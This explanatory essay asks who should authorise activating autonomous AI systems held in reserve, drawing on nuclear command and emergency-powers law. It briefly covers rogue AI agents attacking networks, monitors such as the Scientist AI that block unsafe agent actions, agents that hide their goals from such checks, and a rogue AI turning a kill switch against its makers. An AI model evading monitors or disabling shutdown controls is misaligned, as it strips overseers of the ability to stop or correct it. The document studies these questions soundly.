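# Who may activate autonomous AI systems held in reserve, and on what conditions

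## What it means to hold an autonomous AI system in reserve

An autonomous AI system pursues a goal through many steps and acts on real computers or machines without a person approving each step. A government or company that could soon field such a system may choose not to, or may limit it to a few users or functions. The held-back system could still be useful in an emergency, above all in an attack by someone else's AI, and its owner would then have to decide whether to let it act. That decision is activation, and the person or body whose approval makes it legitimate holds the activation authority. Little has been written about who should hold this authority over AI, so much of the argument comes from nuclear command, emergency law and military practice.

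Suppose a company has trained a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, and has not released it to anyone. Several hospitals and a power supplier report intrusions that are spreading between machines faster than human attackers could manage, and the company's analysts suspect another AI. Their own model could probably trace the intruder, remove it and repair the flaws it used. But it might also shut down equipment that a hospital ward depends on, and the analysts might be wrong about the attacker. Somebody has to decide whether the model may act on these networks, which the company does not own. It is not obvious whether that should be the engineer on duty, the chief executive, the hospitals, a minister or the head of government.

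RAND, an American policy research organisation, has rehearsed a crisis of roughly this type. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of an exercise in which participants sat as a simulated committee of the US National Security Council and advised the President on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Their advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack, because China, terrorists and an AI outside anyone's control required different and incompatible responses. Many participants thought current capabilities were insufficient and wanted a detailed response plan in place before any such crisis. A role-play is poor evidence of how a real attack would unfold, but better evidence of what people in those seats would argue about, which in this exercise was who was responsible.

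### Tools that answer and agents that act

The same model can be a tool or an agent, depending on how its owner has connected it. If an analyst pastes in the code of a hospital's login server and asks whether it contains a flaw, the model is a tool, because it only returns text and the analyst decides what to do with it. The model becomes an agent if the analyst gives it network credentials and tells it to remove an intruder. It then scans machines, logs in, changes settings, reads the results and picks its next step, perhaps hundreds of times before anyone checks what it has done.

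*Mind The Gap* (2026) finds no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI, and proposes one drawn from the technical documentation of six developers. Its main elements are a defined goal, planning, multi-step action through tools and other systems, and minimal human intervention once someone has set the objective. Singapore's framework, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews, uses a looser working definition based on planning across multiple steps. *Mind The Gap* warns that if regulators count only the most autonomous systems as agentic, they create a safe harbour for simpler agents that already plan, use tools and act in a loop. An owner could then hold a system just below the legal threshold in reserve and activate it without anyone's permission.

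*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree and breaks it into three properties. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. Affordances are the actions open to the system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. The paper claims that a system needs all three properties to pose the dangers it describes, and that removing any one would therefore eliminate most of the risk of losing control.

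In these terms, an owner who holds an agent in reserve withholds its affordances but leaves its intelligence and goals intact. Affordances are the easiest of the three properties to restore, since the agent may need only a set of credentials. The agent also keeps some affordances while in reserve, since, as Bengio and colleagues point out, an AI confined to a sealed computer environment can still affect the world through the people who operate it.

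A tool can also become an agent without anyone building a new model. The same paper describes a user who repeatedly asks a question-answering system what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer with outside software, and feeds the results into the next question. A rule that covers only systems sold or labelled as agents would miss this case, so authorization may need to apply to the decision to write the code for this loop.

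### Why anyone would want an agent in reserve

The usual reason for holding an autonomous system in reserve is speed. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* argues that security teams still count on having time to validate, escalate and decide, and that this delay becomes the weakness when an attacker can automatically chain discovery and exploitation. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes autonomous agents as increasingly prevalent in cyberspace and urges the European Union to invest in AI defences.

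Defenders also face constraints that attackers don't. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opens the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that problems of offence are technical and problems of defence are political. An attacker loses nothing by breaking a hospital's network, but a defender who breaks it has failed, and must usually get agreement before touching the system. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports Chismon's conclusion that autonomous defence may struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attack unless defenders approach it differently.

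In the extreme case, the argument for a reserve rests on how bad the alternatives are. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) compares three options the United States might use quickly and alone against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. Exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude could damage electronics, but Vermeer's notional estimate is that covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations, and these would look like a first strike to other nuclear states. Physically disconnecting the whole internet in time would be impossible, and a partial shutdown would cripple the society it was meant to protect. The third option is to use AI against the rogue AI. One version, "hunter/killer AI", would spread through infected systems and remove the rogue program.

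Vermeer considers hunter/killer AI more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative. It would have to break into systems and remain there, defeat an adaptable opponent, and stay under human control. The last two requirements may be incompatible, because a program under tight human control could lose to one under none. Greater computing power might offset this disadvantage, since the defenders could give their system whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to scavenge. Vermeer classes hunter/killer AI as "tool AI", meaning narrow models whose agency has been removed or restricted. However, software that spreads by itself and fights an opponent is an autonomous AI system in the sense used here, and somebody would have to authorise it.

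Bengio and colleagues would rather not depend on such agents, and propose a non-agentic system, "Scientist AI", with two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The system has no lasting goals and keeps no memory between questions. They offer it as a safer course for AI development and as a check on agents that others build anyway. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the proposed action breaks at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Bengio again described the system as a monitor for untrusted agents.

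The proposal is a research plan. According to the proposal, researchers have so far tried the underlying inference methods only on short, domain-specific theories, and more work must show whether the check would hold against an agent that hides its goals. The checking system must also be at least as capable as the agent it guards. Vermeer warns that guardrails strict enough to keep hunter/killer AI under control might leave it unable to compete, and this check could do the same to a system held in reserve. In the opening case, the system's task is to enter a hospital's network without an invitation, which breaks most readings of most safety rules. Someone would have to set the check's threshold for such a case, and that person would hold much of the activation authority.

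### Degrees of activation

Activation can happen in stages, and different people may need to approve each one. The company in the opening case might begin by letting its own staff run the model on its own code and machines, which its management could approve alone. It might then give access to chosen defenders, such as the security teams of hospitals and banks. Whoever chooses them decides who gets protection first, so a government may well want a say. Public release, with safeguards that block dangerous requests, would expose people who never agreed to the risk, and a regulator could claim a veto. Standing permission to act on live networks is a form of advance delegation, in which the authority gives permission beforehand and the system acts once stated conditions hold. The owners of those networks would have to consent, or a public body would have to overrule them.

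These steps do not always go from less power to more. A public version that refuses dangerous requests may do less than the version fifty firms use privately. Narrow standing permissions are also old and uncontroversial. IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act if limits* (2026) notes that firewalls have blocked traffic automatically for years. A useful authorisation would therefore record who may use the system and, separately, what the system may do.

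In current practice, developers withhold AI systems or release them in stages. *UK Cyber FY26 The Defenders Window Threat Intelligence Report*, by the assurance company LRQA, describes tiers of access to AI models for cyber security. Glasswing, the programme for Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, is open to about 50 firms, while a tier known as TAC is open to thousands of verified defenders. These arrangements limit who can use a capability that is already in use. A formal standby reserve would keep a system idle, with a written procedure for its release. The nearest published ideas are Vermeer's hunter/killer AI, which is a concept, and the NCSC's Cyber Shield, which is a plan. Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* describes the latter as agents that find weaknesses and defend against threats in real time, which would make it a permanent service rather than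 a reserve.

### False activation and missed activation

An activation authority can make two kinds of error. False activation means activating the system when the emergency is not real, or when the system will do more harm than good. Missed activation means failing to activate it when it is needed, or activating it too late. False activation can happen even when the attack is real. In the opening case, the analysts may be right about the intruder, but the company's model may still do more damage to the hospitals than the intruder would have done. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout makes the same point about Cyber Shield in Professional Security's article, saying that the wrong defensive action in medical and industrial systems can disrupt as much as the attack.

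Reducing missed activations tends to increase false ones, and vice versa, because the authority has to act on uncertain evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company receives 100 alarms in a year and that ten come from real attacks. If it activates the system only when its analysts are nearly certain, it might miss five real attacks and respond to one false alarm. If a strong suspicion is enough, it might miss only one real attack but respond to twenty false alarms. Waiting for better evidence or asking for another signature can also prevent false activations, but the delay gives an intruder more time to spread.

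How likely an attack must be to justify activating the system depends on how the harm of missing a real attack compares with the harm of activating needlessly. If missing a real attack would be nine times as harmful, and activation reliably works, then activating does less expected harm than waiting whenever the chance of a real attack is above one in ten. But neither the harm ratio nor the reliability is safe to assume for a system that nobody has used in an emergency.

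An owner can reduce the trade-off by limiting what the system may do. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the firm Dariel whom IT-Online interviewed, would decide how much to automate based on the consequences of each action. An agent may isolate one laptop with little or no approval, because a person can easily reverse a mistake. Its authority should narrow as actions become harder to undo or affect more systems, and some actions should be prohibited altogether. Slankamenac suggests that an organisation might accept errors in one or two per cent of the agent's immediate actions and have staff reverse them by hand. That figure is a practitioner's illustration for a company's own machines. It does not apply to a model that alters other people's hospitals and power networks, where a single error may be irreversible.

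According to ITPro, the NCSC offers a similar framework, which helps defenders estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the least risky first. Those actions often consist of advice to a human. Chismon adds that defenders still need research on how to prove that an action rated low-risk really is. Until they have it, a list of pre-approved safe actions rests partly on judgement.

### What an activation rule has to settle

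Any rule for ending the restraint, whether a statute or a page in a company's incident plan, has to answer five questions.

- Who decides? The candidates include one national leader, as with nuclear weapons, several institutions together, the developer, a government with power over the developer, and an international body. A rule may also say that nobody can.
- On what evidence? The rule needs a trigger, meaning an event or finding that permits or requires the authority to consider activation. It should also say whether the authority must know who is attacking, since the participants in RAND's exercise could not choose a response without settling that.
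- How many must agree? A quorum rule, under which for instance two of three key holders must consent, guards against one person's error or bad faith. It also takes longer, and it fails if the attack has cut the key holders off from one another.
- What may the system do? The answer should name the networks, the permitted actions and the actions that need fresh approval. Guidance from the NCSC and its counterparts in four allied countries, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises, warns that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. For many steps, then, the permission at the start may be the only human decision.
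- When does the permission end? It could lapse after a fixed time, when the attack stops, or when a named person withdraws it.

Withdrawing permission from an activated system depends partly on being able to stop it. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports the NCSC's interim advice that an organisation should always be able to halt its agents immediately. Vermeer is less sure that this holds in the worst case. He considers "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would deprive a rogue AI of computing power, and treats an embedded kill switch for them as desirable but perhaps optional, because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. An authority that activated a system without a kill switch would have no dependable way to withdraw permission.

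## One national leader decides: the nuclear model

In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. This rule is usually called sole authority. A government could adopt the same rule for AI. The company whose model might rescue the hospitals would then need the head of government's approval before the model entered their networks. However, the existing arguments for and against sole authority are about warheads, and they apply to an AI system only to the extent that it resembles a warhead.

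### The case for a single holder

Sole authority over nuclear weapons began as a restraint. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces it to August 1945. The Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff had approved the directive to bomb Hiroshima, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described President Truman's part as one of "noninterference". The day after the Nagasaki bombing, the Chief of Staff wrote that nobody was to release a third bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. In 1948 Truman told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb, and that September the National Security Council made the president's control official policy. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, also describes sole authority as a guard against rogue commanders and mistakes by launch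 crews.

The argument from speed came later, when Soviet missiles could reach the United States. A missile fired from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast in about 15. Whitlark (2019) argues in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* that one person can act faster than the 535 members of Congress, and with less risk of a leak.

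Giving the authority to one person also makes clear who is responsible. When a committee makes a bad decision, its members can blame one another, which a president who orders a strike alone can't do. Knight-Boyle objects that requiring a second key holder, such as the Secretary of Defense, would give an unelected official a veto over an elected president. If the second person were dead, out of reach or unpersuaded, the country might be unable to respond to an attack. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, even Blair, a former missile launch officer and a critic of the system, approves of placing authority with the presidency and outside the military.

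The record offers some support for letting one leader decide. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, a study of each president's experience with nuclear command, finds that most were horrified by the war plans they inherited and sought to avoid nuclear use, although many made nuclear threats. No president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945. But this record covers fourteen people in one country, none of whom faced an actual nuclear attack, and fear of retaliation would probably have restrained a committee too.

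### From the president's order to the launch

Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service describe what would happen if the United States detected an incoming attack.

1. Satellites pick up the heat of the missile launch, and officers at two military commands judge how likely it is that an attack is under way. Ground radars can add confirmation about ten minutes after launch, but the president may decide before then.
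2. Senior officers and officials join the president in an emergency conference and explain the options. A military aide who is always near the president carries a prepared list of strikes in a briefcase called the "football". The president can choose from the list, ask for a new plan if there is time, or wait. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide.
3. The president gives a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves the caller's identity and nothing else. It does not unlock any weapon, and it does not show that the order is lawful or sensible.
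4. The command centre at the Pentagon turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. This could take as little as a minute.
5. Launch crews open locked safes, take out their own codes and compare them with those in the message. They then act under the two-person rule, which means that nobody can fire a weapon alone. Land-based missiles stand in squadrons of 50, each with five crews of two officers. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys together, and two crews are enough to launch the squadron's missiles even if the other three refuse. A submarine launch reportedly requires four people.

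Land-based missiles can leave about two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Nobody can recall them.

The two-person rule restrains the crews but not the president. Officers in an underground launch centre don't know why an order has come, and they presume it is legal. Knight-Boyle concludes that only the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would know enough to question it. They would have more time to do so if the president called when there was no warning of an attack. General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked what was happening and why the president wanted to discuss nuclear weapons. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed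 order more often than to a refusal.

This procedure separates the authority to order a strike, which the president holds, from the physical ability to carry one out, which rests with crews who must wait for the order. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, finds the same distinction in US military doctrine, which has one term for the exercise of presidential authority and another for the facilities, equipment and people that carry it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that this infrastructure includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

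Authority to use nuclear weapons has often been separate from the ability to use them. The bombs of the late 1940s had no locks, so anyone who possessed one could set it off, whatever the policy. By contrast, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory after the Soviet Union broke up, but Russia controlled the codes. A government that claimed the authority to activate a private company's model would at first lack the ability, because the company's staff would hold the credentials.

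### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the legitimate leader orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who has served on the National Security Council staff, analysed this as the always/never problem and distinguished two styles of command. An assertive system guards against unauthorised use through locks, codes and rules that stop subordinates from acting alone, but an enemy who kills the leader or cuts communications may prevent any response. A delegative system helps ensure a response by giving commanders the weapons and the freedom to use them if they lose contact, though a commander may then act by mistake or without good reason.

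An AI reserve would face the same problem, but its failures would also include activations that the right person approved in error. A missed activation would be a failure of "always", but "never" covers only accidental and unauthorised use. A president who orders a strike because of a false alarm has made a terrible mistake, but the command system has worked as designed. Likewise, a perfect lock on an AI system would not stop the right person from approving a false activation.

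Permissive action links are code locks built into warheads. They serve the "never" requirement by preventing a weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. President Kennedy ordered them for US nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, partly because allied countries had some control over weapons on their soil. Early versions were little more than combination locks with three numbers. The most recent type takes a twelve-digit code and disables the weapon after several wrong attempts. Engineers place the components deep inside the warhead, which should make the lock extremely difficult to remove.

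The US military resisted these locks for a long time, because a fault or a missing code could leave its weapons useless in a war. A former launch officer later claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, and that crews used checklists to confirm this setting until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman. If the claim is true, Strategic Air Command had effectively disabled locks that were meant to restrain its own officers.

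Advance delegation helps ensure that nuclear weapons can always be used when needed. In the 1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a nuclear order from the president to the forces. At a meeting in February 1956, President Eisenhower asked his advisers whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon he had. That April he gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. In 1959 he approved broader instructions that allowed certain commanders to respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him.

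Eisenhower helped draft these limits because he feared giving commanders too much freedom, but the authority spread further than the limits suggest. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific from Hawaii, lost contact with Washington for part of every day. Felt passed similar authority to his subordinates, whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with Hawaii. In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate commander could start a nuclear war if he faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president.

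A separate set of standing orders, code-named Furtherance, directed the forces to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The orders applied even if the attack was conventional and only one of those countries had carried it out. President Johnson changed them in October 1968 after every adviser at a meeting recommended the change.

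Presidents then withdrew delegated authority in stages. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal delegation, held by the commander of North American air defence since the 1960s, appears to have ended in 1992. Submarine crews remained technically able to launch on their own until 1997. Kehler says delegation was withdrawn because its risks had come to outweigh its benefits. Better early warning and communications also made it easier to give up. The details remain classified, so outsiders cannot confirm that no delegation survives.

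The government did not officially confirm Eisenhower's delegation of nuclear authority until 1998, when it declassified some of the documents. Until then Americans had heard only that the president alone could start a nuclear war. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, thought the secrecy was self-defeating, because delegation discourages an enemy from killing the president only if the enemy knows about it.

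The Soviet Union's answer to the same problem was Perimeter, a partly automatic system that entered service in the 1980s. According to people who worked on it, Perimeter was normally switched off, but the leadership could turn it on in a crisis. It would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether the military command was still in contact. If it detected explosions and no contact, a small crew in a protected bunker would gain the authority to launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. According to most accounts, a launch still required this crew, despite the system's nickname, "Dead Hand". Perimeter's defenders argue that it made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who doubted a warning could turn it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real.

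### Britain and India

War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, finds no single national model for authorising nuclear use. Almost all nuclear states claim to have some form of the two-person rule, and some have arrangements to pass authority to another person if the leader is lost.

In Britain the prime minister decides, and also decides in advance what should happen if an attack destroys the government. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander may open it only after concluding that the government no longer exists. The prime minister can reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, hold back, use their own judgement, or join an ally's forces. When the prime minister leaves office, the navy destroys the letters unopened. The submarines can fire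 without a code from London, so the safeguards against unauthorised use are naval discipline and the rule that several people must take part in a launch.

These "letters of last resort" are a form of advance delegation, though a prime minister may use one to forbid retaliation as well as to permit it. They take effect much later in a crisis than Eisenhower's instructions, when no political leader is left to ask. A government could leave a similar letter with the agency or company that holds an AI system in reserve, but the letter would need a different test for opening it, because an attacker who can disrupt communications could make ministers unreachable without harming them.

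Under arrangements India published in January 2003, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. An Executive Council, chaired by the national security adviser, supplies information and carries out the decision. The published statement mentions alternative chains of command for a retaliatory strike but does not explain how the Political Council would settle a disagreement, so a dominant prime minister might in practice decide alone. A council fits India's policy better than America's because India has declared that it will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. If its forces can survive the first attack, the council does not have to meet while missiles are in the air.

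### Who can check the holder

The main objection to sole authority is that the outcome depends on one person's judgement on one day. Blair (2020) argues in *Loose cannons* that a president's unrestricted authority, combined with plans for first use and for launching on warning of an attack, creates an existential risk. Blair worries that a president could start a nuclear war without cause, and also that the system could push a president into retaliating too quickly. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope", and asked how anyone could apply reason at such a time.

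Officials have sometimes tried to restrain a president informally. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told military officers to check with him or the Secretary of State before carrying out a nuclear order. General Mark Milley gave officers a similar instruction near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates had no duty to follow either instruction, and that Schlesinger and Milley might have had little legal power to stop an order. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is not very worried about a president who orders a strike on an ordinary day, but he thinks there is much less protection against one who behaves erratically during a war, when a legal justification is easier to find.

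Relying on one person also creates a practical weakness. After Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the code card still in them, and the FBI recovered the card from the rubbish.

In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) propose that before the military could carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons first, the Secretary of Defense would have to certify that the order came from the president, and the Attorney General would have to certify that it was legal. Either could appoint someone to act for them. Betts and Waxman want to stop reckless orders by giving officers legal grounds to refuse an order that lacks a certificate. They also want to keep officers from refusing a proper order because they doubt its origin or morality, and the certificates would reassure those officers. The certificates would also help against a hacker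 or rogue aide who inserted a false order.

Whitlark replies that extra approvals would add delay and complexity, and so weaken deterrence. Adversaries might take advantage if they came to doubt that the United States could act on a president's order. A CSIS brief on proposals to involve the cabinet or congressional leaders records the same concern, including about the effect on allies who depend on American protection. Whitlark would rather have defence and legal officials discuss possible scenarios with Congress in peacetime, and have leaders practise making the decision.

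The objection about time is weak against Betts and Waxman, because they exempt any response "under conditions of enemy attack", and a president considering first use usually has longer than ten minutes. Knight-Boyle makes a better objection: somebody would have to decide whether those conditions existed, and an argument about that could delay the response the exemption is meant to protect. The credibility objection is also harder to dismiss, because the United States has long kept the option of first use partly to reassure its allies.

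The exemption for retaliation would remove most of the check if it were applied to AI. A rule can treat nuclear first use separately from retaliation because first use is a decision to start a nuclear conflict. The usual reason to activate a defensive AI system is that an attack has already begun, so nearly every activation would be exempt. A rule for AI would need a different distinction, such as one between actions that staff can reverse and actions that they cannot.

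### Statements on human control

Governments have begun to say that AI must not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over that decision. Shanahan welcomes the agreement but notes that it is not binding, and calls the wider international consensus one of principle rather than practice. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in a 2022 United Nations working paper, without mentioning AI. A draft of the US State Department's later declaration on military AI also contained such a commitment, but the published version left nuclear weapons out.

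Congress declared in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 that, as a matter of US policy, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section sets a standard for AI in the nuclear system and gives no one authority over other AI systems.

These statements keep a human in charge of nuclear use, but they don't settle which human should authorise a powerful AI system or how much that person must understand. Shanahan worries more that AI may shape a leader's decision without the leader knowing, through intelligence reports and other analysis produced outside the nuclear system. The same could happen to a president asked to activate an AI system. If the company's own model had identified the attacker and recommended the response, a human would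 still give the order, but largely on the model's evidence.

### Warheads and AI models

Sole authority works partly because warheads are physical objects that belong to the state. The United States has nearly four thousand, each in one place. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) notes that federal law lets the president direct civilian agencies to deliver nuclear weapons to the Defense Department. In Truman's time, a civilian commission had custody of the bombs, so the military could not use them unless the president had them delivered.

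A trained AI model is a set of files, so a thief can copy it without removing the original, and the owner may not notice. A stolen warhead would be missing from its bunker, and the lock inside it would go with it. The owner of a model could encrypt the files and divide the key between two people, but the protection would fail if anyone had an unencrypted copy. The company would normally need such copies to test or run the model.

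Private ownership also weakens the chain of command. A US officer who disobeys a lawful order risks up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. A company's engineers have no comparable duty to a head of government unless a statute creates one, and they may be able to start the system without asking anyone. Carrying out an order may also take fewer people. Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that a president who wanted an unprovoked strike would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow the process down. An autonomous AI system might need only one employee with the right credentials. The two-person rule is one of the easier parts of the nuclear system to copy, because the owner could require a second person to approve the command.

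A president almost never has to decide whether to use a warhead, because warheads have no everyday use. A model that finds software flaws does, and companies will want to run it on their own code and offer it to customers. If the head of government had to approve each of these uses, officials would soon be approving the routine ones in the leader's name, which would bring back advance delegation. Activating an AI system is also harder to recognize than a nuclear launch, because it can happen in stages and no single stage need look like the step that the law reserved for the national leader.

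The arguments for a single holder are weaker for AI, though not equally so. The credibility argument depends on an adversary who studies American procedures and fears the response. Another government might fit that description, but a criminal group or an AI outside anyone's control might not. The speed argument is based on the flight time of missiles. If an AI attack spread within seconds, any national leader would be too slow, and if it took several days, there would be time to consult others. A leader deciding alone has a clear advantage only between those extremes. It may also be possible to halt an AI system after activation, whereas nobody can recall a missile, so many activations should require less authority than a nuclear strike.

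Truman's original reason is stronger than the later ones. He wanted one civilian, answerable to the public, to have the power to refuse what military commanders might think necessary. The same power would be valuable where an AI system could cause irreversible damage, enter networks without their owners' consent, or act in a way another state might mistake for an attack. A law that reserved these decisions for the national leader would have to define them by their effects, because the same model could repair a company's software one day and attack a foreign network the next.

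## Several institutions decide together: the emergency-powers model

A head of government who may activate an AI system in an emergency has a motive to declare one, because the declaration opens private networks to a tool the government directs. A company would also gain, since activation would put its product into hospitals that never bought it. Constitutions have long addressed this kind of temptation, usually by giving emergency powers to someone other than whoever declares the emergency, and by having those powers lapse unless somebody renews them. Such rules are needed because, as Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, the temptation to exploit or invent crises can be irresistible when a declaration lets the head of state suspend rights. The literature on these rules concerns wars, terrorism and disasters, so applying it to AI is an analogy.

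### Rome and Rossiter

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Roman Republic gave one man, a dictator, command in an emergency. The Senate would propose that the two consuls, the chief executives for that year, appoint him. The consul who made the appointment could not name himself, so both had a reason to resist unless the danger was serious. The dictator served for six months at most, depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years and says none broke the time limit.

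The six-month limit is less certain than this account suggests. Some historians think recorded practice contradicts it, and the Roman historian Livy has one dictator object to a six-month term as unorthodox. There is better evidence that each dictator was restricted to a specific task, such as fighting a war, holding an election or driving a ritual nail into a temple wall. A dictator appointed to hold an election could not take command of an army against the Senate's wishes. Custom required a dictator to resign when he had finished his task.

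Rome stopped appointing dictators at the end of the third century BC. By the time Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, nobody alive had followed the customs that had once limited it, and Caesar later became dictator for life. The owner of an AI reserve would hope never to use it, so customs could not develop through use, and law and technical controls would have to enforce its limits from the start.

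The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter turned the Roman practice into general rules. His *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) argued that no government can survive if it rules out dictatorship when the nation's life is at stake, and listed eleven criteria for keeping such a dictatorship constitutional. Those who will hold the emergency power must not decide when to begin or end it. The government must provide for its end before it starts. The holders may depart from normal law only as far as the crisis requires, their measures must not have permanent effects, and they remain answerable for everything they do. Weimar Germany, one of Rossiter's cases, broke the first of these rules. Article 48 of its constitution let the president declare an emergency and govern by decree, and in the republic's last years governments relied on it for ordinary legislation.

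Rossiter's rule would disqualify most of the obvious candidates for deciding whether to activate the company's model to try to rescue the hospitals. The company would gain customers, a security agency that ran the model would gain access to networks, and a minister would gain power over both. A judge or a hospital regulator would gain little, but would also know little about the attack.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

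Ackerman admires the Roman design but thinks it would be odd today, because voters choose leaders partly for their ability to handle a crisis, and a country with a Churchill would not want to replace him. He would let the executive begin the emergency but make it steadily harder to continue, an arrangement he calls a "supermajoritarian escalator".

| Period | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks at most if the legislature is not in session | The executive alone |
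| Next two or three months | A majority of the legislature |
| Next two months | 60 per cent |
| Next two months | 70 per cent |
| Every later renewal | 80 per cent |

The emergency ends if it does not get the necessary votes. At the last stage 21 members out of 100 can end it, so a government cannot keep it going with its own party's votes alone. Ackerman expects this to give presidents a reason to use the powers sparingly from the first day, since they will soon need opponents' votes. The scheme also helps legislators who are afraid of looking weak. They can vote for the emergency in the first days, when it would pass anyway, then vote against it later and say they have already supported it twice.

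A simple majority at each renewal would not be enough. Ackerman notes that Israeli law limits an emergency to one year but lets parliament renew it by simple majority any number of times, and that Israel had been under an official state of emergency since its creation.

Ackerman also worries that legislators might not be told enough. After an attack, the security services want to hide their mistakes, and the need to win votes gives the executive another reason for secrecy. He would therefore guarantee opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency.

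Ackerman's figures suit the problem he had in mind, occasional terrorism that frightens the public without threatening the state's existence. But an AI attack might begin and end within a week, inside the period he leaves to the executive, and no vote would take place until it was over. His scheme is therefore better at limiting how long a permission lasts than at checking the decision to grant it. An AI version would need shorter periods. For example, one duty officer might authorise reversible actions for an hour, two of three key holders might extend that to a day, and a legislative committee might have to approve anything longer.

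Some scholars would rather have no emergency procedure in law. Ackerman discusses Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet's suggestion that officials facing a grave crisis should openly break the law and then ask the public to ratify what they did. This would keep emergency measures from becoming legal precedents. Ackerman replies that officials who present lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up more fear and keep breaking the law. AI adds a further difficulty, because a refusal to ratify could punish the engineer who activated the system but could not repair a power network it had damaged. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) responds to Ackerman on different grounds, criticising the fashionable talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril.

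### The case for deferring to the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, think schemes like Ackerman's rely on the wrong institutions. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive during an emergency, as they usually have in the United States, because the executive has the intelligence reports and can act quickly and in secret. Judges know less than the officials whose decisions they review, and a delay of a few days may do more harm than the error it prevents.

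Posner and Vermeule also reject the idea that legislators and judges would be calmer than presidents. Fear affects all of them, so a vote in the week after an attack may delay the decision without improving it. They also doubt that emergency powers regularly outlive the crisis and accumulate. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that elections and public opinion restrain a modern president more than statutes do.

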